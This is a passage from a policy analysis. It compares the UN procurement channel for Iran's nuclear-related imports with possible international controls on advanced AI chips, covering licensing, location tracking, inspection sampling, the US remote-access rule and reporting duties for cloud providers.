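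The catch-all rule's main weakness was that it failed when officials never considered the question. A presumption protects against that, but it also catches honest companies. Holland & Knight note that designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized", so those without separate approval face immediate disruption. A similar rule for Iran's imports might have stopped much ordinary factory equipment, but a presumption is much easier to administer for advanced chips because so few plants make them.

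### Who would apply, who could refuse and how long it would take

The table compares the channel with American chip licensing. The American time limit comes from the general US Export Administration Regulations.

| | Procurement channel | US chip licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | exporting state | the company exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chips |
| Who can refuse | any member of the working group, including Iran | the US government |
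| Time for a decision | up to 50 working days | 90 calendar days, not counting certain pauses |
| Exempt transfers | notice to the Security Council | monthly reports for US-headquartered recipients in five countries |
| Checks after delivery | exporting state, or the IAEA for Part 1 goods | US officials, with the host country's cooperation |

One company may fabricate a chip in Taiwan, another may build it into a server, and a reseller in Singapore may sell the server to a data centre in Malaysia. Under the channel's rules, the first state that needed approval applied on behalf of the others. For most leading chips, the first state might be Taiwan, which is not a member of the United Nations, so a chip agreement would need its own list of participants.

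The American rules handle resale better than the channel did, which relied on the Iranian user's promise about later transfers. Under the American rules, a company in Malaysia that wants to pass controlled chips to another company there may need a licence, even if it had nothing to do with the original purchase. Because the smuggling cases mostly involve diversion by resellers and brokers, a chip agreement would need to require approval for each change of owner, or at least an entry in a register.

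The channel's rule that a single refusal blocks a purchase would be hard to carry over to AI chips. Six governments reviewed Iran's purchases, and none of the six needed the group's permission to equip its own factories. In a chip agreement led by the United States and China, the two would be competitors as well as large buyers of computing power, so either could refuse a purchase to hold up a rival company's data centre for commercial reasons. The agreement would therefore have to limit the grounds for refusal, for instance to cases where the buyer would not accept inspections, and provide a way to overrule refusals made on other grounds.

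China's presence would also cause the same problem as Iran's seat did, because a buyer's government would learn which of its companies the others suspected. The files would reveal more than a proposal for one milling machine, since the size and date of an order can show how large an AI model a company intends to train. Members might accept a neutral office that read the full files and told governments only whether the buyer had passed. But governments would have to trust that office with intelligence, which they were reluctant to share even inside the Procurement Working Group.

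Review time depends more on the number of applications than on the number of chips. An order of 100,000 chips for one data centre is a single application, and might be easier to investigate than ten small orders from trading companies. The channel took about seven weeks per proposal on average when it received roughly one a month. A chip agreement would bring many times more. The Wisconsin Project's warning that volume would overwhelm the reviewers proved wrong for Iran, but could well prove right for chips.

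Delay is also expensive. Ten thousand H100s would have cost about $310 million in 2025. If we assume that such chips are useful for four years, waiting the channel's maximum of ten weeks after manufacture wastes about 5 per cent of that time, worth about $15 million. A company could avoid much of this loss by applying when it orders the chips, since manufacturers often need months to deliver.

Approving trusted buyers in advance would reduce the number of applications to review. The United States had a programme of this kind for data centres, but the November 2026 rule abolished it along with most of an earlier licensing system. The exception for preapproved entities in the Emirates still uses this approach. The Megaspeed case suggests that granting or withdrawing a company's approval should automatically do the same for its subsidiaries.

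### Locating chips after delivery

Approving a sale gives little assurance of where the chip will be six months later, and no state is publicly known to have inspected goods sold through the Iranian channel. The American controls have the same gap, although officials carry out some end-use checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls depend on the ability to verify users after the sale but do not provide it.

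The Chip Security Act is meant to fill the gap. The Commerce Department would choose among several methods, including site inspections, sworn company statements and signals from the chips themselves. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026. That text would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement, and it calls for "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a company expecting the auditors could move incriminating goods before they arrived. The wording does not forbid surprise visits, so the department could still require them.

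Sworn statements are the weakest method because, like Iran's end-use certificates, they come from people with an interest in the sale. In several of the prosecutions, the alleged smugglers had already produced false papers.

A chip's location is harder to fake if the chip itself reports it. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a chip answers messages from servers in known places, and each server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore receives a reply within ten milliseconds, the message and reply together covered at most 3,000 km, and the chip is within 1,500 km. That is consistent with a data centre in Malaysia and rules out Guangzhou, which is about 2,600 km away. A smuggler can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than the speed of light allows.

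The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its responses. If smugglers extract the key, another machine in Malaysia can respond in place of a chip in China. Scher and Thiergart therefore think the method probably needs chips with better protection against tampering. The method also works only when a chip is connected. A chip that doesn't respond might be in China, in a warehouse or broken, so somebody would have to visit the site or ask for the chip.

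The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that chip tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

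Nvidia's later conduct partly supports Foster's account. Eastland reports that at the end of November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require "neocloud" customers (specialist companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. This shows that tracking works with a cooperative customer, but not that the software would withstand a customer trying to deceive it.

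Cost seems less of an obstacle. Infobae cites a September 2026 finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, that signals from chips would be the cheapest of the bill's options. But the bill would not allow anyone to switch off a chip found in the wrong country. Foster plans to propose a stricter system that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before going online.

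### How many chips to check

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a company has imported 100,000 chips and 2,000 of them, or 2 per cent, are missing. An inspector picks 150 serial numbers at random from the delivery records and asks to see those chips. Each has a 0.98 chance of being there, so the chance that all 150 are there is about 0.98^150, or 0.048. The inspector therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

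For a missing share *p*, the number of checks that gives a 95 per cent chance is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The size of the shipment hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. With 10,000 chips instead of 100,000, the inspector would still need nearly 150 checks to detect a 2 per cent loss. The share that is missing matters a great deal:

| Share missing | Chips missing out of 100,000 | Random checks needed |
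|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | about 30 |
| 5% | 5,000 | about 60 |
| 2% | 2,000 | about 150 |
| 1% | 1,000 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | about 3,000 |

A clean sample of 150 makes it unlikely that 2 per cent or more of the shipment is missing, but it could miss a smaller loss that is still serious. The American limit on remote computing corresponds to 750 H100s, only 0.75 per cent of this shipment, and an inspector would need about 400 checks for a 95 per cent chance of detecting their absence. If each chip were twice as powerful, 375 missing chips would provide the same computing power, and the inspector would need about 800 checks. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) similarly argues that inspectors checking chips for signs of forbidden training need larger samples as chips improve.

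The calculation fails if the company chooses the sample, because it will show the inspector 150 chips that are present. A company with two data centres could also move chips from one to the other between visits, so inspectors would have to visit both at once or arrive at short notice. Baker suggests requiring sites to hold chips for a minimum period before shipping them on, so that an operator cannot always claim that the chips on the inspector's list have just left.

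The inspector must also be able to tell one chip from another. A label on the casing is poor evidence, since EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists relabelled goods among the smugglers' alleged methods. An identity that inspectors can verify electronically would be better. For chips still in storage, inspectors could put tamper-evident seals on the crates, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says the IAEA does with nuclear material. If a seal is intact, they should not need to unpack the crate.

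Servers commonly hold eight of these chips, and smugglers are likely to take whole servers, so checking all eight chips in one server counts as roughly one check instead of eight. An inspector who examined all 152 chips in 19 servers would have only about a 32 per cent chance of noticing that 2 per cent of the servers were gone.

A single missing chip would not prove smuggling, because chips fail and owners send them back to the manufacturer. The company would need to keep records of repairs and disposals, and the inspector would need to check some of those too. Even so, this would be much less work than visiting scattered Iranian factories to look at one machine in each, because one visit to a large data centre could cover most of a sample.

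### Few makers, many buyers

A chip agreement's main advantage over the Iranian channel would be the small number of manufacturers. A handful of plants make the most advanced AI chips, whereas many companies around the world make carbon fibre and machine tools, and nobody had a full account of what they produced. A register could start by recording every chip the plants made, which would give inspectors a total to check against. Chips that a company bought secretly would then be missing from another holder's records, even if the buyer never applied for approval.

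The large legal trade in AI chips makes suspicious purchases harder to spot. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that companies produce millions of AI chips a year, and that the chips are easy to carry and have many civilian uses. Reviewers of Iranian imports could treat an order for a centrifuge-grade material as unusual, whereas an order for 10,000 AI chips is now ordinary business for a data centre. Reviewers of chip purchases therefore have to look for grounds for suspicion in the buyer's ownership, electricity supply or record, all of which take longer to check than a specification. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, and these disclosures would give reviewers some of this information.

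An import channel also does not cover what a country makes for itself. When Iran made its own centrifuge parts, the channel could at least review the imported materials. A Chinese company that buys Chinese chips imports nothing that a chip-approval system would review, and an American company that installs chips at home might not export anything. An agreement to limit both countries would have to cover domestic sales and the chips already in use.

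Baker's scheme addresses this by monitoring the chip factories. Instruments on the production machines would record output, inspectors would watch the exits, and suppliers' sales would show whether a plant was buying more materials than its declared production needed. This is a form of procurement monitoring applied to chipmakers instead of chip buyers, and it would require access to some of the most closely guarded factories in the world.

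The United States can limit Chinese chip production only by restricting the tools. The third bill attached to the defence package, the Match Act, would further limit sales of chipmaking equipment by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Eastland reports that American officials would first negotiate with allied governments and then impose the controls on foreign companies. ASML expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, so the Dutch government has a good deal to lose by agreeing.

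## Why rented cloud capacity needs different checks

A company that cannot buy advanced AI chips may still be able to rent them. It can open an account with a data centre in another country, send its data over the internet and download the trained model. Customs officers have no shipment to stop, and an inspector who counted the chips would find none missing. By contrast, an Iranian company that rented time on a machine tool in Dubai would still have had to bring the finished parts home through a port.

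A rental can also start and change much faster than a purchase. Anyone with a payment card can often rent a few chips within minutes, though a customer who wants thousands usually has to reserve them. A customer who rented chips to forecast the weather can start training a language model the same afternoon, without a new contract. An end-use certificate like Iran's would help little, because the address of the chips does not identify the customer, and the customer may be using them for something else by the next day.

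### How much computing a month's rental provides

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Suppose that a customer rents 10,000 of them for 30 days, which is 2,592,000 seconds, and keeps them 40 per cent utilised, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. The total is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations

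That is just over the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Renting the chips would cost about $22 million at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, compared with about $310 million to buy them.

Now suppose the customer splits the job among providers. The table compares two possible thresholds, 10^25 operations and the American limit of 12 million TPP, each applied to one provider at a time. Each H100 counts for about 16,000 TPP.

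| Arrangement | Operations per provider | TPP per provider | Over 10^25 operations? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider: 10,000 chips for 30 days | 1.04 × 10^25 | 160 million | yes | yes |
| Four at once: 2,500 chips each for 30 days | 2.6 × 10^24 | 40 million | no | yes |
| Four in turn: 10,000 chips for 7.5 days each | 2.6 × 10^24 | 160 million | no | yes |
| Fourteen at once: about 714 chips each for 30 days | 7.4 × 10^23 | 11.4 million | no | no |

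Using several sites at once is awkward, because chips training the same model constantly exchange results, and the links between cities are much slower than the cables inside a building. The customer can avoid this problem by using the providers in turn, saving the partly trained model as a file and copying it to the next provider to continue training.

The TPP limit catches both four-provider arrangements because it counts the chips a customer can use, however briefly. But it doesn't restrict how long the customer uses them, so a customer with 750 H100s could stay within the limit and still reach 10^25 operations in about 13 months. The fourteen-provider arrangement stays under both thresholds unless somebody adds up the computing that all the providers supply to the customer.

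### What a services clause for computing would say

Resolution 2231 covered services such as training and finance, but only those connected with goods on the control lists. If the drafters had put AI chips on a list, a lawyer could have argued that renting one out was a service connected with its use. But the clause set no minimum amount, so on that reading an hour on one chip would have needed the Security Council's approval, as would a month on 10,000.

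An equivalent clause for computing would therefore need a quantity and a period. It might require approval before a data centre gave a restricted customer, or anyone acting for that customer, more than 10^24 operations on controlled chips in any 90 days, counting what other providers had supplied. It would also need to cover a customer who rented the chips for a permitted purpose and then used them for another. The total across providers would be the hardest part to apply, because no provider can see its competitors' sales.

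### The American rule on remote access

The closest existing provision to such a clause is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on chip exports, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre abroad will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China and Iran.

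The rule reverses BIS's earlier advice that supplying computing power was not an export. BIS gave that advice on the grounds that the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that cloud companies had worked on that understanding for nearly twenty years.

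BIS now regulates rented cloud capacity through its export controls on chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer of the chips. Chips that arrived lawfully in Malaysia can therefore need a licence when the operator takes on a large Chinese customer, even if nobody moves them. The duty falls on whoever has the chips, even if they played no part in importing them.

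The rule also counts capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work between them. The fourteen providers in the example might fall under this definition if the customer connected their sites to train one model. But each provider would see only its own 714 chips, so it might not know the sites were linked. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the rule leaves unclear whether an operator must add up the computing it provides to separate restricted customers.

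The rule applies to exported hardware, which leaves a gap for chips that stay in the United States. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia seems to fall outside the rule, because nobody has exported those chips or transferred them within a foreign country.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. In December 2025, senators proposing the Remote Access Security Act said that companies could train models on American chips remotely and that BIS "has no authority to require a license" (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025). The bill would give BIS that authority. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not voted on it when BIS issued its rule. It was not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach to the defence package. If a court accepted the senators' reading, BIS could probably defend a licence requirement for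 shipping new chips more easily than one for serving a customer with chips already installed.

Even the Senate bill may not cover every kind of rental. IAPS's research brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the bill defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly and recommends expanding the definition.

### Duties to know the customer and report training

The November rule requires chip suppliers to do much of the checking. A supplier must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether companies from the restricted countries own or control them directly or indirectly. BIS expects the supplier to keep records of those checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knows about a prohibited use.

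As with the presumption for chipmakers, a supplier gains nothing by not asking questions. But the burden is heavy, because the rule also covers data centre customers that train models for a restricted company or provide models to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators will need new contracts requiring customers to disclose their own customers.

The United States has also considered placing duties directly on its cloud providers. In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring them to verify the identities of foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. BIS had not adopted the proposal when the Biden administration ended a year later. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would instead let providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*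 (2026). A provider that reported a valuable customer would lose revenue, while a competitor that didn't report would not, so providers would probably report mainly customers they already wanted to drop.

Customer checks are compulsory in one narrower case. Since January 2026, exporters seeking case-by-case review of H200 chip sales to China have had to certify that there are safeguards on customers and remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

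Rules on reporting large training runs have mostly applied to the developer. An American executive order of October 2023 required companies to report runs above 10^26 operations, ten times the size of the example, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. A developer that wants to hide a training run can fail to report it. A second report, from the cloud provider, would let regulators check the developer's account.

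### Which restricted companies rented abroad

As the United States tightened its export controls in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced US AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to data centres built to serve Chinese customers, but acknowledges that some of the chips probably went on to China. Import figures cannot distinguish chips that stayed in these data centres from chips that were sent on.

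The reports about particular companies vary in strength:

- **Moonshot AI:** The US government alleged that this Chinese developer used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, which also cites reports that it sought access in Europe.
- **Alibaba and ByteDance:** Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* mentions allegations that both trained language models in South-East Asia to get round the restrictions.
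- **China Telecom:** Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports the discovery of Nvidia's B300 chips in a data centre that the company used. It does not give the location, so this could be a case of smuggling instead of renting.
- **Megaspeed:** The Singapore company, already under criminal investigation over chip diversion, had links to Alibaba. Business filings show that an Alibaba subsidiary financed a Malaysian company connected with it, according to Head Topics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity*. Financing does not prove that Alibaba used the chips.

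None of these reports gives the number of chips or the length of the rental, so outsiders cannot compare the rentals with the 10^25 example. Head Topics offers better evidence of demand. In November 2026, people familiar with the matter said that a major Chinese cloud provider and smaller AI companies were considering reserving capacity abroad before the rules tightened. The sources were anonymous, but the companies would have had little reason to rush if renting had been unimportant to them.

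Renting was also widely thought to be lawful. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) still described it that way in July. BIS now maintains that an October 2023 rule, which barred exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, already covered some of these arrangements. According to WilmerHale, BIS says the existing licence requirement applies where a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing remotely. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable". The reports therefore show Chinese companies renting capacity when most lawyers considered it lawful, and they provide little evidence of how well those companies could hide it if it were banned.

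Nvidia announced its own limit in November 2026, and will no longer sell to operators that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese companies. This resembles BIS's test for past arrangements, but the new American limit is a fixed 12 million TPP. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to one Chinese company and satisfy Nvidia, although that is about 65 times the American limit. An operator with 1,000 could rent out 600 without exceeding the American limit, but Nvidia would stop selling to it.

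### Approval before use

The Iranian channel took about seven weeks on average to decide a proposal, which is long enough for a customer to finish the 30-day training run. If every rental had to wait for approval, renting would lose its main attraction for the great majority of customers, who are not under suspicion.

Approval makes more sense for large reservations by restricted customers, because they often arrange these in advance. The reviewer could approve a yearly amount of computing and let the customer choose the jobs, rather than review each job as it would the purchase of a milling machine.

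The American transition period may be too short for operators to obtain a licence. An operator that already provides a significant amount of computing to restricted companies must hold a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to continue doing so. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that applying by then is not enough. The general time limit for deciding an American export licence is also 90 days, not counting pauses, so an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting at the deadline.

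Prior approval also depends on the customer's plans staying the same. A company approved to run a translation service could train a new model instead, and the approval itself would not reveal this.

### Continuous reporting by the provider

Under continuous reporting, providers would tell a regulator how much computing each large customer had used, and the regulator would add up the totals. Each of the four providers renting out 2,500 chips supplies 10^18 operations a second. If each had to report as soon as a customer reached 10^24 operations, all four reports would arrive after about 11.6 days. By then the customer would have completed about 4 × 10^24 operations, just under 40 per cent of the job.

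That threshold is equivalent to nearly 1,000 H100s for a month, so it would exempt most small businesses. It would also miss the fourteen-provider arrangement, because no single provider reaches 10^24 in 30 days. A lower threshold would detect that customer but require reports on many more companies. Monthly reports without a threshold would also detect the customer, but only after the training had finished.

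Reporting has an advantage over the Iranian channel because a provider can cut off a customer in minutes, whereas nobody could make a buyer return a misused milling machine. But the customer would still have its last saved copy of the model and could continue elsewhere, so the regulator would have to warn other providers quickly.

### False names and resellers

Adding up reports works only if they show which accounts belong to the same customer. A company could open its four accounts through four front companies, just as Iran's buyers used front companies to place orders. The American rule depends on where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, so a new Singapore company with a local owner on paper could pass a simple check.

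Providers have useful evidence, such as who pays the bill, who controls the company and where its engineers log in from, although login locations are easy to disguise. It may be more useful to ask why a company with six employees and no products needs 2,500 chips. Splitting the job among more front companies makes each order less suspicious, but it also means more accounts to set up and more people who could make a mistake.

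A data centre may lease a whole hall to a reseller, which rents the chips to others and may not want its landlord, who could be a competitor, to see its customer list. The reseller could report directly to the regulator instead, using a reference number for the leased chips. The regulator could then compare what the data centre supplied with what the reseller accounted for.

Suppose a reseller leases 5,000 chips for 30 days, or 3.6 million chip-hours. It reports 3 million hours of customer use and 400,000 idle hours. The missing 200,000 hours equal about 280 chips running all month. A faulty meter could explain the difference, but the regulator would know which reseller to ask. Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of accounting for uranium.

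### What a provider can tell without reading the data

A provider already records how many chips each customer uses and for how long so it can bill them, so a rule based on quantity requires no access to the customer's data. Telling training from other work is harder. Training a large model typically keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them in a regular pattern. When a company runs a finished model for the public, demand usually rises and falls with the time of day, and the chips work in smaller groups. A provider can often see these differences in power use and network traffic even if the customer has encrypted everything.

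The signs are not conclusive. Some scientific simulations also use many connected chips steadily for weeks. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, can look like ordinary use because it generates many answers. A customer trying to hide a training run could add meaningless traffic or pause at night, though this would slow the run somewhat. Providers that rent out whole servers may also see less than those that manage the software.

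The American limit largely avoids this difficulty because it applies to access to computing, whatever the customer does with it. It makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social network. The data centre must provide computing only for such a system, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. But a social media company may also develop language models, and a record of chip-hours would not show which system the company was training.

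A regulator could ask a customer for an explanation when the pattern of use did not fit the declared purpose, and send an independent inspector, bound to secrecy, to examine the software if the answer was unconvincing. If the customer refused and left, the regulator could require other providers to turn it away until it agreed. Reading all of the customer's data would be a bad remedy, since it might include medical records, trade secrets or the model itself.
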